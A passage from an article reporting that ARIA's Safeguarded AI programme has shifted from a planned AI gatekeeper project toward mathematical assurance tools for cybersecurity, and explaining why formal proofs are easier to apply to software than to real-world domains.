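ARIA has since changed direction. *Safeguarded AI* states that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". The programme had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit body to develop the machine-learning capabilities it needed. ARIA now wants to build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and demonstrate their value in cybersecurity, with Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, so this is not evidence that a gatekeeper cannot work. But proofs are easier to use in cybersecurity. A rule such as "no input can make this program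 write outside its own memory" concerns only the software and the processor, so verifying it does not require a model of patients, customers or the weather.
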